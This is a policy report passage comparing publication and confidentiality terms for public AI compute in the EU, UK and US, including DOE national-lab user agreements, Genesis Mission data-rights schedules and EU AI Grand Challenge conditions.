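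The EU's planned AI gigafactories make the division between free and paid time more important. They would be far larger than the AI factories, and private investors would pay much of the cost. These investors will expect to sell computing time to customers who want confidentiality. A publication rule for a whole gigafactory would bind customers who pay full price and receive no public support. Attaching the rule to publicly funded computing time would be fairer, and the tender and hosting agreements would have to identify that time separately.

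### A higher subsidy for publishing

EU state-aid rules, which limit how far governments may subsidise particular businesses, already allow larger subsidies for companies that share their research results. The General Block Exemption Regulation of 2014 lets governments support research without first asking the European Commission if public money stays below a set share of the project's costs. That share rises by 15 percentage points, up to a total of 80 percent, if the company disseminates its results widely through conferences, publications, open access repositories, or free or open-source software.

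| Size of company | Industrial research | With wide dissemination | Experimental development | With wide dissemination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 80% | 45% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 75% | 35% | 50% |
| Large | 50% | 65% | 25% | 40% |

The bonus can greatly reduce the amount a company has to contribute. Suppose a large company receives €100,000 of free computing time for experimental development. At a limit of 25 percent, it has to contribute at least €300,000. If it agrees to publish, the limit rises to 40 percent and its minimum contribution falls to €150,000. A small firm's minimum contribution would fall from about €122,000 to €67,000. A company can weigh these savings against the value of secrecy, and it can still refuse to publish.

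The incentive has weaknesses. A company can earn the same 15 points in other ways, such as by working with a university that pays at least a tenth of the costs and may publish its own results. "Widely disseminated" is also vague, and a conference talk might satisfy it. The limits apply to aid from national governments, but generally not to EU money that a body such as EuroHPC manages directly. The bonus therefore matters most for the time that host countries award from their own share of the machines, which is at least half of the total. The regulation was due to run until the end of 2026, and its replacement may contain different figures.

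The UK's AI Research Resource uses exactly the percentages in the columns without dissemination and offers no bonus for publishing, so a British company receives the same support whether it publishes or not. UKRI could offer an extra 15 percentage points to companies that make their results public, if British subsidy law allows it. This would be a small change to the existing guidance, and companies with valuable secrets could still apply on the present terms.

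### Lighter terms for firms

Small firms have a reasonable case for lighter publication terms. A start-up's training method may be its only advantage, and investors may lose interest once a larger competitor can copy it. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* argues that many companies cannot compete without large machines and that many start-ups go abroad to grow. A publication duty that kept such firms off public machines could lead more of them to leave.

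The objection that public computing time subsidises private companies is also serious. Sovereign AI gives a few chosen companies free computing time worth up to about £3 million each, while their competitors pay commercial prices. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of the Bristol centre, recognised the risk when he told TechInformed, in *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case*, that Isambard's prices should not be "so cheap that it distorts the market". Unlike matching funds or share options, publication would reduce the unfairness, because a start-up that lost the competition could at least learn from the winner's results.

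The size of the award seems a better basis for lighter terms than the applicant's legal status. A firm that uses 20,000 GPU-hours to test a prototype receives about £62,000 of compute and may learn little that would interest anyone else. A duty to publish would take up its time and produce a thin report. A company that trains a model with a million GPU-hours has received a substantial public investment, and its results are more likely to matter to other developers and to researchers studying model safety.

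The published British terms nearly reverse this. They clearly require a university team with a small Gateway award on Isambard-AI to make all its results public, though it would probably have published them anyway. A start-up can receive a hundred times as much computing time under an offer that doesn't mention publication.

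## Charging for confidentiality: the user agreements of US national laboratories

The national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE) let users choose whether their results become public, instead of tying this to the application route, and charge those who keep results confidential. In *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*, a talk to supercomputer users, Martin (2025) described publishing and covering the costs as two ways to "pay" for time at a national facility.

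The Department of Energy (DOE) approved standard terms for non-proprietary users of its science facilities in 1983 and for proprietary users in 1991. In 2008 it extended both sets of terms to all its laboratories. It also issued model agreements, which it hoped would need little or no negotiation (Department of Energy, 2008). The terms still reflect their origin in laboratory instruments such as X-ray sources. For example, the smallest unit of charge in the model proprietary agreement is an eight-hour shift.

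### The two agreements

Argonne National Laboratory's *Differences between non-proprietary and proprietary research* gives the main terms:

| | Non-proprietary use | Proprietary use |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | Free | Full cost recovery |
| Results | Users must intend to publish, and results are public | Users may keep results private |
| Inventions | Users may keep title, but the government gets a free licence | Users may keep title, and the government's rights are very limited |
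| Laboratory scientists | May collaborate | May give limited technical support |
| Review | Peer review | Peer review or another impartial process |

The duty to publish is weaker than it looks. The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* for non-proprietary facilities covers users who "intend to publish" in the open literature. The model agreement attached to it sets no deadline for publishing and no penalty for not doing so. Users only have to send the laboratory any article for comment 14 days before publication. The agreement also rules out payments between the laboratory and the user, so the laboratory would have no basis for billing a user who kept the results secret.

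However, the government gets unlimited rights in the project's technical data, which means it may use, copy or disclose them for any purpose, even if the user does not publish them. Technical data are defined as recorded scientific or technical information in any form, which would seem to include the weights of a trained model. The government could therefore have the right to publish a model that a company trained for free. In practice, the laboratory can publish only what it has. Users must give it a non-proprietary final report and any data named in the project description, so a laboratory that wanted the weights would have to name them there.

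The terms for proprietary use are in a separate waiver with the same main title, the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* for proprietary facilities. The user pays some or all of the estimated cost in advance and marks its secret documents as proprietary data. The laboratory and the government may not disclose properly marked data to outsiders, but they may challenge the marking. The user must remove its data before the agreement ends, because the government gets unlimited rights in anything left behind. The user must still give the laboratory a report on the work, but may leave out any secrets.

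The people who run the machine can still see a paying company's data. Under the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guide*, users should expect no privacy, and staff and vendor employees with administrator rights can see all data on the system. The facility's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) also gives approved subcontractors access to a company's proprietary information unless the lead investigator objects. The subcontractors must keep it confidential, but a company with valuable model weights may worry more about theft than about publication.

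The two agreements also differ on patents. By law, DOE can claim title to inventions made under its agreements, but it has waived that claim for users. A non-proprietary user can own the patent, but the government may use the invention free of charge and keeps "march-in rights", which let it have the invention licensed to others in certain circumstances, such as when the owner doesn't put it to use. Neither term applies to proprietary users. DOE justified this partly by saying that, in its experience, proprietary users rarely invent anything at the facility and mostly use it to test a material or confirm earlier research. That reasoning fits AI poorly, because a company that trains a model on a public machine creates its most valuable product there.

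Laboratory staff may operate equipment for proprietary users but may not join their research. A company that wants both confidentiality and scientific help has to negotiate another kind of contract, such as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). DOE's partnerships with AI companies also use negotiated agreements.

### Secret inputs and open results

INCITE (2024) allows secret software and input data on the free track, so users pay only if they want to keep their results secret. A drug company could train a model on its private library of molecules for free if it published the model's predictions.

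The same rule could suit safety research. Suppose a company brings an unreleased model to Frontier to test whether it deceives its users. The weights are an input and can stay secret, while the test results are an output and should be open. If the company retrained the model during the project, the new weights would be harder to classify. The template user agreement defines proprietary data as trade secrets developed outside the project, including "minor modifications". A lightly adjusted model might stay protected, but a heavily retrained one probably would not.

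Input data is protected only if its owner marks it as proprietary. Otherwise, the government's unlimited rights extend to data "specifically used" in the project. The laboratory also promises confidentiality only for the number of years written into the agreement. Some facilities are stricter than INCITE. The Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, allows non-proprietary users to bring only non-proprietary data.

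Oak Ridge bars users from storing information on the design or development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not they pay for confidentiality. This could rule out some tests of whether an AI model would help someone build such a weapon.

### INCITE awards

INCITE offers computing time on a scale that matters for AI. It allocates 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Another DOE competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), allocates 30 percent, and the directors of the computing centres award the remaining 10 percent. Both American and foreign companies can apply to INCITE.

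A million node-hours is 4 million GPU-hours on Frontier, which has four GPUs per node, or 6 million on Aurora, which has six. That many node-hours would occupy all of Frontier for about four and a half days. Even the Frontier figure is almost three times the largest award in the British open access call, although the chips differ. According to Martin's figures, 30 INCITE projects shared 22.6 million node-hours in Aurora's first year, an average of about 750,000 each.

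INCITE puts proprietary and non-proprietary proposals through the same peer review, so a company cannot secure an award by paying. Historically, a quarter to a third of new proposals have won awards. A company that wants to keep its work confidential must contact the INCITE manager before the call closes. If reviewers need confidential information to judge the work, the company must submit it separately, under a non-disclosure agreement arranged with the manager at least a month earlier.

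The material then goes to reviewers, typically 5 to 10 percent of whom come from industry. The reviewers sign a standard confidentiality agreement and must declare conflicts of interest, but INCITE keeps them anonymous, so the applicant does not know who has read its plans. An AI company might find this a bigger obstacle than the fee.

Most proprietary work may happen outside INCITE. Martin listed proprietary projects under the 10 percent of computing time that the directors allocate, which is open all year and suits urgent or smaller jobs.

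### What secrecy costs

Non-proprietary users get their time for nothing, so the price of secrecy is the whole bill for proprietary use:

price of secrecy = node-hours × GPUs per node × rate per GPU-hour

INCITE charges proprietary projects on a full-cost-recovery basis but does not give a rate in its guidance for applicants. Under the model agreement, laboratories set their rates at the start of each fiscal year and may revise them during the year, so a company planning a three-year project cannot be sure of its total bill.

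The table prices an award of one million node-hours at three possible rates. The lowest is the $0.171 per GPU-hour in Oakland University's *Matilda HPC Cluster Rates 2025-FY26*, a cost-recovery price for extra time on a small university cluster. The middle rate, $1, is an assumption. The highest, $4, is close to the British government's valuation of its own AI computing time, assuming $1.30 to the pound.

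| Rate per GPU-hour | Frontier (4 million GPU-hours) | Aurora (6 million GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.171 | $684,000 | $1.03 million |
| $1 | $4 million | $6 million |
| $4 | $16 million | $24 million |

A company awarded a million node-hours on Frontier would pay nothing if it published its results. If it kept them secret, it would pay $4 million for the same computing time, at $1 per GPU-hour and four GPUs per node.

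The fee is an inexact measure of what secrecy is worth to the company, because paying it also changes other terms. A proprietary user avoids giving the government a licence to its inventions but loses the chance to work with laboratory scientists. INCITE assigns each major project an expert in its field who takes part in the research, and a company new to these machines may need that help.

The company can also buy computing time from a commercial cloud provider and publish nothing. If the same work costs less than $4 million there, the company has little reason to pay the laboratory. The laboratory therefore can't charge much more than the market price for confidential work unless the company needs something that only Frontier or Aurora offers.

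### Partial disclosure instead of payment

DOE has also let some companies keep most of their results secret without paying full cost recovery. Its *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users* dates this arrangement to 2007, when INCITE began offering it to industrial users. The laboratory and the company agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data for public release, and the company may keep everything else private. The government gets no general licence to the company's inventions.

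Oak Ridge piloted the same terms for its directors' awards in 2009, for one year and with a limit of three projects. DOE removed the limits in 2011, and the number of projects grew from two in the first year to nine in fiscal year 2014. DOE then extended the terms to ALCC, starting with the 2015 awards. To qualify for these terms under ALCC, a company must use no federal funding for the project and do the research without laboratory scientists. Foreign-controlled companies need special approval.

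DOE's main reason was that many companies winning ALCC awards were small or medium-sized and needed to protect their intellectual property, but often could not afford full cost recovery. Congress had also asked the department to show that it was working more with industry.

Under this arrangement, a company that can agree on a short list with the laboratory pays nothing, rather than the price in the table, and still keeps its most valuable results private. DOE does not define "meaningful", and neither side has much reason to insist on a long list, since the company wants to protect its method and the laboratory wants to attract industry. For an AI project, the list might include a model's test scores but leave out its weights and training method. A list could be useful for safety research if it had to include safety test results, even the bad ones.

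It is unclear how widely the arrangement still applies. INCITE's current policy mentions only full cost recovery for proprietary use, but the Department of Energy's *DOE Designated User Facilities* notes that certain industrial users of supercomputers may qualify for a special agreement. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility tells companies they can use Frontier without a fee if they release "meaningful research results" and use their best efforts to publish them.

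At some facilities, users cannot pay for confidentiality. The Joint Genome Institute, for example, offers only the non-proprietary agreement. The policy at NERSC, DOE's supercomputing centre in Berkeley, is confusing because the centre's rules on appropriate use forbid producing proprietary results, yet it has also issued a *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016).

### Which track companies choose

Most users seem to release their results rather than pay for confidentiality. Oak Ridge reports that most of its projects do so, and the Molecular Foundry reports that nearly all of its projects are non-proprietary. Neither gives a number or separates companies from universities. Academics want to publish anyway, so these statements are little evidence of how companies weigh secrecy against money.

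The best evidence on companies is old and covers only three of them. The Council on Competitiveness' *Feedback on INCITE Program by Industrial Awardees* (2009) reports interviews with Procter & Gamble, DreamWorks and Boeing from late 2008. Procter & Gamble ran open-source code on an open project and called the contract process very smooth. It had considered proprietary work but decided against it at first.

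DreamWorks wanted to test its animation software on a larger machine while keeping exclusive ownership of the code. Its lawyers spent so long on the intellectual property terms that only about 15 months of the two-year project were left for the work. The company also gave up on collaborating with laboratory scientists because it feared the laboratory might claim ideas they had seen. Boeing struggled to transfer large amounts of data back to its own systems over secure connections.

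DreamWorks' experience suggests that delay and lost expertise can be major drawbacks of secrecy. DOE's standard agreements may have shortened negotiations since then, but they still don't allow proprietary users to collaborate with laboratory scientists. All three companies were satisfied overall and would have considered applying again.

### The case for and against a price

One advantage of charging for confidentiality is that officials do not have to judge whether a company's secrets deserve protection. Under the NAIRR pilot's rules, a team can say that it could not release its model, and nobody has a clear basis for disagreeing. At a national laboratory, a company that claims its results are too valuable to publish has to pay to keep them confidential. A company that refuses to pay $4 million probably values secrecy at less than that. When a company does pay, the taxpayer recovers the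 cost of the computing time.

Charging for confidentiality works only if the laboratory makes sure that non-proprietary users disclose their results. Otherwise, a company can choose the free track, submit a vague final report and never publish. The model agreement would make this easy unless the laboratory specified in advance which data it wanted. An agreement could address the problem by requiring any user who has not published within, say, two years to pay the full cost of their use.

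The strongest objection is that the fee depends on how much computing a project uses, which may have little to do with how much the public loses when the results stay secret. A company that uses a million node-hours to improve its advertising system would pay the same to keep its results secret as one that uses as many to find a safety flaw in other developers' models.

Cost recovery also doesn't account for the projects that a proprietary user displaces. Frontier has a fixed number of nodes and INCITE turns away most new proposals, so when a company gets time for confidential work, another team goes without time for work it might have published. The fee helps the government pay the facility's running costs, but it doesn't add machine hours that year. Peer review reduces this problem only if reviewers give enough weight to whether others will be able to use the results.

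A uniform price is also hardest on small firms. A $4 million fee could take most of a start-up's funding, so it would have to publish or go elsewhere. The fee would be a minor expense for a frontier developer, which may not need either track anyway. The fee therefore puts the least pressure to publish on the companies whose unpublished safety research is likely to matter most.

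## Agreeing data rights with AI companies: the Genesis Mission

DOE wrote its standard user agreements long before AI companies had models worth protecting. For the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, it has drafted new terms that explicitly cover training data and model weights. It has also signed memoranda with the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The drafts are the clearest evidence so far of the terms a government offers to attract such companies.

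President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, datasets and AI models, and to draw up standard agreements for outside partners. It also called for clear policies on intellectual property, covering ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation. It required partnerships to protect federal research assets and maximise public benefit, but left DOE to decide whether partners would have to publish.

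### The 24 memoranda

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the four frontier developers, along with chipmakers such as AMD and Nvidia, cloud providers such as Microsoft and Oracle, and XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. Each organisation had either answered a DOE request for information or already had a project with the department and its laboratories. DOE said that any products would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they will not depend on one company's hardware, but it mentioned no other condition on the results, such as publication.

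A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend to do and leaves firm commitments to later contracts. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum this way, as a framework for sharing information and a path to "potential follow-on agreements" once the parties have specific projects. On that description, OpenAI has not yet promised DOE any research, so a publication condition would have nothing to cover.

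### Models for the laboratories

In most public compute programmes, the government supplies computing power to applicants, but in DOE's arrangements with frontier AI developers, the company is often the supplier. OpenAI has installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Google DeepMind has offered scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its AI tools for science, and Lawrence Livermore has made Anthropic's Claude available to its staff. As with donations to NAIRR, a condition on the recipients of public compute does not bind a company that supplies the models.

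The companies get something in return. At an event that OpenAI organised with the laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists at nine sites tried its models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for future systems. Few companies could hire that range of expertise. OpenAI also values the laboratories' facilities, modelling tools and data, for example in fusion research. If DOE wanted these companies to publish, it could make publication a condition of access to its scientists and data, since the companies may not need its computers.

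At least one of these projects is safety research. OpenAI and Los Alamos have developed tests of how scientists can safely use AI systems in a biology laboratory. Other developers could use the results, including any that reflect badly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI explained the purpose of the work but did not say whether either party has to publish its findings.

### The funding competition

The Department of Energy (DOE) opened a competition for Genesis Mission research in March 2026, with about $294 million available. According to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), first-phase projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and second-phase projects receive an estimated $6 million to $15 million over three years. The original call, as copied in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, is open to all types of domestic applicant except certain non-profits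 that lobby. Large companies can therefore apply, which they cannot do under NAIRR.

DOE expects the companies in a project to share up to 20 percent of the project's budget, and they must pay at least 20 percent of their own research costs. In a $15 million project, companies could share $3 million of public money if they put in $750,000 themselves. For a frontier developer, $3 million is a small sum. A company can also join a team without taking any money, as long as it contributes ideas to the research.

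Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the projects chosen in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The terms affect many more companies than the 19 that lead projects, because every second-phase team must include an industrial partner. The largest project, a $60 million nuclear energy programme, has more than 20 industrial partners.

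DOE makes these awards through "other transactions", which are neither ordinary contracts nor grants. DOE's *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023) explains that most of the rules for contracts and grants do not apply to them, which can help the department work with organisations that would not otherwise do DOE-funded research. Because few outside rules apply, DOE has to write any publication duty it wants into the agreement itself.

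The Department of Energy posted the terms on 2 July in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). Each award combines a main agreement with one of two data-rights schedules, "Open" or "Proprietary". The department's document list in *The Genesis Mission* (2026) includes a revised sample from 20 July, so signed agreements may differ from the 2 July text.

### The Open schedule

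Even the Open schedule does not require publication. The recipient is "encouraged to publish or otherwise make publicly available the results", with no deadline. This provision is weaker than the NAIRR pilot's expectation and much weaker than the duty in the Isambard-AI contract. A team that publishes must credit DOE and get the department's approval before issuing a press release.

The government's rights are far stronger, because it gets unlimited rights in all the data the team delivers, much as it does under the non-proprietary user agreement. Unlike that agreement, the terms explicitly list model weights among the "AI artifacts", along with datasets, code, prompts and test suites. DOE could therefore publish a delivered model even if the team never wrote a paper about it.

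However, DOE has no duty to use this right, so a delivered model could stay in a government archive. DOE also cannot publish what it never receives, so the list of deliverables in each agreement matters at least as much as which schedule the agreement uses.

The Open schedule has no confidentiality marking for material that a company developed earlier at its own expense. If a company trained its commercial model further on DOE data and delivered the result, the government would seem to get unlimited rights in the whole model, including the part the company had paid to develop. A frontier developer would probably refuse to deliver weights on those terms.

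### The Proprietary schedule

The Proprietary schedule doesn't encourage publication. It lets the recipient mark two kinds of results as protected: "curated data", which the team has cleaned and organised for AI training, and "model data", which are any data the team generates while creating the model. The government may not disclose marked results to outsiders for a set number of years, which the sample leaves blank, but it may show them in confidence to its contractors and laboratories. Once the term ends, the government has unlimited rights.

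The term will often be five years. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), under which a contractor runs Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, includes a clause for the same competition. The clause allows up to five years unless DOE authorises something else. In AI, disclosure would lose most of its value in that time, because few developers in 2026 would learn much from the weights of a model trained in 2021.

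Private material that a company brings to the project gets longer protection. The company may mark it as "limited rights data", and the government then cannot disclose it to the public without the company's permission. This restriction has no end date. It is less clear whether it covers an existing AI model, because the definition of limited rights data excludes computer software. The sample defines privately developed software separately but provides no marking for it. A company that regards its model as software would want to fix this during negotiations, when DOE gives recipients editable copies.

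Some results must stay unprotected. In the version of the agreement that pays by milestone, a company may not mark these as confidential:

- a summary report
- general test or performance results that demonstrate breakthroughs, milestones or achievements
- general data that show progress towards DOE's technical targets
- research data that appear in the project's publications

The list resembles the "meaningful list" of public results that DOE has accepted from some industrial users of its supercomputers, except that DOE wrote this one in advance. But it favours good news, because it covers achievements, such as a high score on a test of fusion predictions, and leaves out failures, such as a finding that the model invents data when it cannot solve a problem. DOE could correct this by adding the results of agreed safety tests to the list, whether good or bad.

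The same list could also weaken the Open schedule. It appears in the milestone table, which otherwise lets teams mark everything they deliver while curating data and building the model. The milestone table prevails over the data-rights schedule if the two conflict. An official who attached the Open schedule but left the table unchanged might therefore let a team keep its model confidential.

### Foreign customers and open release

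Under the Proprietary schedule, companies need DOE's written approval before giving non-public data or intellectual property from the project to an organisation owned or controlled by a "foreign country of concern". This requirement has no end date. The sample lists China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus as countries of concern, and DOE can add others.

A second rule covers all other foreign countries, including allies. For two years after the agreement ends, a company needs approval to share the results with any organisation under foreign ownership or control. The schedule also mentions foreign "interest", which could include an American customer with a foreign shareholder. For a company that sells one model worldwide, this rule could be a bigger obstacle than a duty to publish a paper.

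Both rules exempt intellectual property that a company licenses to the general public free of charge, for example under an open-source licence. A company could therefore release a model publicly on the day the project ends, but would need permission to sell it to a Canadian manufacturer. This gives a company with foreign customers some reason to release its model openly, though probably not enough if the model is worth a lot of money.

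The exemption in the two-year rule covers both intellectual property and non-public data, while the exemption for countries of concern mentions only intellectual property. The sample defines intellectual property as inventions, copyrights and trademarks. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, so a careful company would check with DOE before releasing them.

If a company breaks either rule, the Department of Energy may remove the protective markings and publish the data. The sample has no comparable penalty for a team that ignores the encouragement to publish.

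### Reports and sharing plans

More information may become public through the reporting rules than through the publication clause. Every recipient must submit a final report with "full disclosure of all major developments", including the original hypotheses, the methods and any problems encountered. DOE posts scientific and technical reports on its public website, OSTI.gov, unless they contain patentable material, protected data or data from certain small-business programmes. Reports must leave out classified, export-controlled and personal information.

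For a project under the Open schedule, the reporting requirement comes close to a duty to publish. The team must submit the report within 90 days of the end of the agreement and describe what went wrong as well as what worked. Under the Proprietary schedule, the company may mark most of the report as protected, so the public may see only the summary and the general results.

DOE can also enforce this duty more easily than a computing centre can, because under the milestone version it pays for each stage only after it has accepted the work and received the required reports. A team that skips its final report risks losing the last payment.

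Before signing, each team must also submit a plan for managing and sharing its data. The plan must list the software, datasets and models that the team will release under open-source licences, and specifically justify any departure from the standard definition of open source. This rule is better designed than the NAIRR pilot's "to the extent possible", because the team must give its reasons in advance to an official who can question them. The duty is still not firm, since a team may cite business confidentiality or American competitiveness as a reason to withhold something.

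Another requirement concerns the American Science Cloud, DOE's platform for sharing scientific data and models. The call for applications said only that successful models "may" become part of it, but the sample milestone for building a model requires the team to provide the model to the scientific community through the cloud. DOE could reconcile this with the Proprietary schedule by letting scientists run a model without downloading its weights. Researchers could then test the model's behaviour for themselves, which might be more useful for safety research than a paper by its developer.

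The main agreement also limits how long DOE can delay the release of dangerous findings. A team that thinks its results may need classification must send them to DOE and restrict access while it waits. If DOE has not replied within 30 days of receiving them, or 90 days for information about nuclear energy or materials, the team may share them. NAIRR teams have no such agreed period. The agreement's rule covers national security, however, and would not clearly apply to a new way of breaking a commercial model's safeguards.

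### Working with a laboratory

A company that works with a national laboratory signs a further contract, the AI Bridge Agreement. It uses the legal authority for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the partner. The law allows the government to keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, which is probably where the usual time limit for protected data comes from.

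Under the Bridge Agreement, a Genesis Mission company can work alongside laboratory scientists, keep the results confidential for years and receive public money for the research. Ordinary user agreements, including those for proprietary users of Frontier, do not offer this combination. The company has to pay part of its own costs, but the required share is the same whether its results are open or proprietary.

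Each side must let the other review a paper before publication. The reviewer has 30 days to object in writing, and the publishing side must consider the objections but doesn't have to accept them. A company therefore cannot veto a laboratory's paper merely because the findings are embarrassing, but it can stop the laboratory from disclosing properly marked data, which may remove the most informative results.

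For projects with confidential data, the parties also sign a Data Use Agreement that sets out who owns the model and who may use it. In the Department of Energy (DOE) template, the weights of a fine-tuned model may belong to the party that trained it, to both parties or to the company alone. If the company deploys the model, DOE and the laboratory must keep it within the government and its contractors for two years after the project. They may then distribute it, apparently even if the five-year protection has not ended.

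The template also includes safety terms. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure, the parties must try to elicit harmful behavior from it and assess its safety. They may restrict access to a high-risk model or withhold it entirely. Every released model must come with a short document describing its training sources, test results, limitations and known risks. A company that keeps its model private does not have to produce this document, even though outsiders cannot test the model themselves.

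Projects that need a laboratory supercomputer must also follow the facility's own rules, so a company with a Proprietary schedule should check which user agreement covers its computing time. Under the free, non-proprietary agreement, the company might have to publish results that its Genesis Mission agreement allows it to protect.

### Who chooses the schedule

The sample gives each award one schedule but does not specify who chooses it, and DOE's answers to applicants' questions do not address this. The Fermilab contract is clearer about companies that work as a laboratory's subcontractors. "Projects including open research" must use the open clause, and all others the proprietary one. The choice depends on the kind of research, as it does under EuroHPC's rules, but the contract does not define open research.

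For direct awards, the team probably proposes the data rights and DOE decides. The lead investigator must state in the data-sharing plan which results should stay confidential, and DOE's patent lawyers approve the rights that come with curated data. A company that wants the Proprietary schedule would presumably describe its project as commercial from the start. Because companies pay nothing extra for secrecy, officials have to judge whether they need it. DOE's charges for proprietary computing time were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

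### Changes since March

The Department of Energy (DOE) posted the first version of its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) on 31 March, before applications were due. The Open schedule in that version already gave the government unlimited rights in delivered data, but it had no publication clause and did not encourage the team to publish. By July, DOE had added the encouragement to publish, the article on posting reports publicly, and a statement that it intends the agreement for "publicly releasable research".

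The Proprietary schedule barely changed between the two versions, so DOE made the terms slightly more open for teams that had already accepted openness but asked nothing new of companies that wanted confidentiality. A second form of the Bridge Agreement, without a Data Use Agreement, also appeared in July. It seems to be for open projects, which have less confidential information to manage.

### One model under both schedules

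Suppose an AI company joins a three-year project with a national laboratory in January 2027. It further trains its own general-purpose model on the laboratory's fusion data, produces the new weights in January 2029 and delivers them to DOE. During testing, the team finds that the model sometimes invents simulation results. The project ends in January 2030. The table assumes that protection lasts five years and that DOE has adapted the milestone table to fit each schedule.

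| | Open | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Paper about the model | DOE encourages it | No encouragement or duty |
| New weights | DOE may publish them from January 2029 | DOE must keep them confidential until January 2034, or January 2032 if the company deploys the model under the Data Use Agreement |
| Company's original model, if delivered | No protection | Confidential with no end date, if it counts as limited rights data |
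| Sales to foreign customers | No limit in the schedule, but export law applies | DOE's approval needed until January 2032, and indefinitely for countries of concern |
| Finding that the model invents results | Should appear in the public final report in 2030 | Company may be able to keep it confidential until 2034 |

The last row matters most for AI safety. Other laboratories might be using similar models in their own simulations and would want to know about the fault immediately. Under the Open schedule, they should learn of it within about 15 months of the model's completion, even if the company publishes no paper. Under the Proprietary schedule, they might wait five years unless the company chose to warn them.

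The company could avoid some of these consequences by keeping its original model on its own servers and delivering only the curated data and test results. DOE would then have no weights to publish under either schedule. But the company would have trouble meeting the milestone that requires a model on the American Science Cloud, and DOE could refuse to pay for that stage.

### Agreements with the frontier developers

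Little is public about what the four frontier developers have agreed to. DOE named them as signatories in December 2025 but didn't release their memoranda. OpenAI described its work with the laboratories in some detail and expected later agreements to govern specific projects, but it gave no terms on publication, data rights or confidentiality. The July announcement of 278 projects doesn't clarify the terms either, since the breakdown by Inside Government Contracts gives the number of companies leading projects but not their names.

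The sample agreements are therefore evidence of what DOE is willing to offer, but a frontier developer may have negotiated different terms. A company that supplies models to a laboratory for a fee or as a gift may not use these agreements. A company that joins a funded team without taking money would still have to sign a project agreement with its partners, and that agreement would settle who owns the results and who may publish them.

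DOE may be able to publish those project agreements. Each team must give the department a signed copy, with unlimited rights, before receiving its first milestone payment. The team may black out sensitive business information. Publishing the rest would show which companies accepted the Open schedule, how many years of secrecy the others obtained, and whether the laboratories could report faults in the companies' models.

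## Requiring an open model in return for compute: European prizes and national model programmes

The EU has run two competitions that give AI companies time on public supercomputers and ask for openness in return. The 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge is a good test of whether companies comply, because the winners' year of computing is over and anyone can look up what they released. The 2026 Frontier AI Grand Challenge calls for a much larger model, and the winner can't publish a paper instead of releasing it.

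### The Large AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission and EuroHPC launched the first competition in November 2023 through AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI contests. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that the competition attracted 94 proposals. Four winners were announced in June 2024. They were Lingua Custodia, a French company that makes language software for finance; Textgain, a Belgian company that analyses hate speech; and two translation companies, Tilde in Latvia and Unbabel in Portugal.

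Each winner received €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on either LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, or Leonardo, in Italy. The computing time was worth far more than the cash. Two million GPU-hours would cost about £6 million at the British government's valuation of its own machines, although the chips differ. EuroHPC later found 800,000 hours on a Spanish machine for a fifth company, Multiverse Computing, which accepted the same duty.

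Only small and medium-sized companies could apply to AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, which explicitly excluded universities, large companies and consortia. The open-model condition therefore applied only to businesses.

The winners had 12 months to develop a model with at least 30 billion parameters. According to CORDIS, they would then "have to" release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. LUMI announced the same terms but wrote that the winners "are expected to" do this, so it is unclear, as with the NAIRR pilot, whether this was a duty or an expectation.

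The word "or" matters more, because it let each winner choose the less burdensome disclosure. The announcements do not define "research findings", so a short paper on one experiment might be enough.

The licence is also hard to interpret, because under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, a licence that forbids commercial use is not open source. The organisers presumably meant that winners had to allow at least non-commercial use and could keep the right to sell the model. A university could then study the model, but another start-up might not be able to build a product on it.

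Small companies seem willing to accept a condition like this, judging by the number of proposals. A company could submit one proposal for each of the two machines, so the 94 proposals came from at least 47 companies, or more than 11 for each of the four original prizes. The British Sovereign AI offer also attracted many start-ups, but it had no stated publication duty. But the European duty was light, and far fewer companies might have applied if winners had had to release their models for any use.

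### What the four winners released

| Winner | Public model | Parameters | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | TildeOpen | 30.7 billion | September 2025 | CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use |
| Lingua Custodia, now Dragon LLM | Dragon 3B Base alpha | 3.6 billion | October 2025 | Not named in the announcement |
| Textgain | Two CaLICO checkpoints | 7 billion each | By December 2025 | Not named in the model listing |
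| Unbabel | Probably EuroMoE | 2.6 billion | Probably by December 2025 | Apache 2.0 for the preview version, which allows commercial use |

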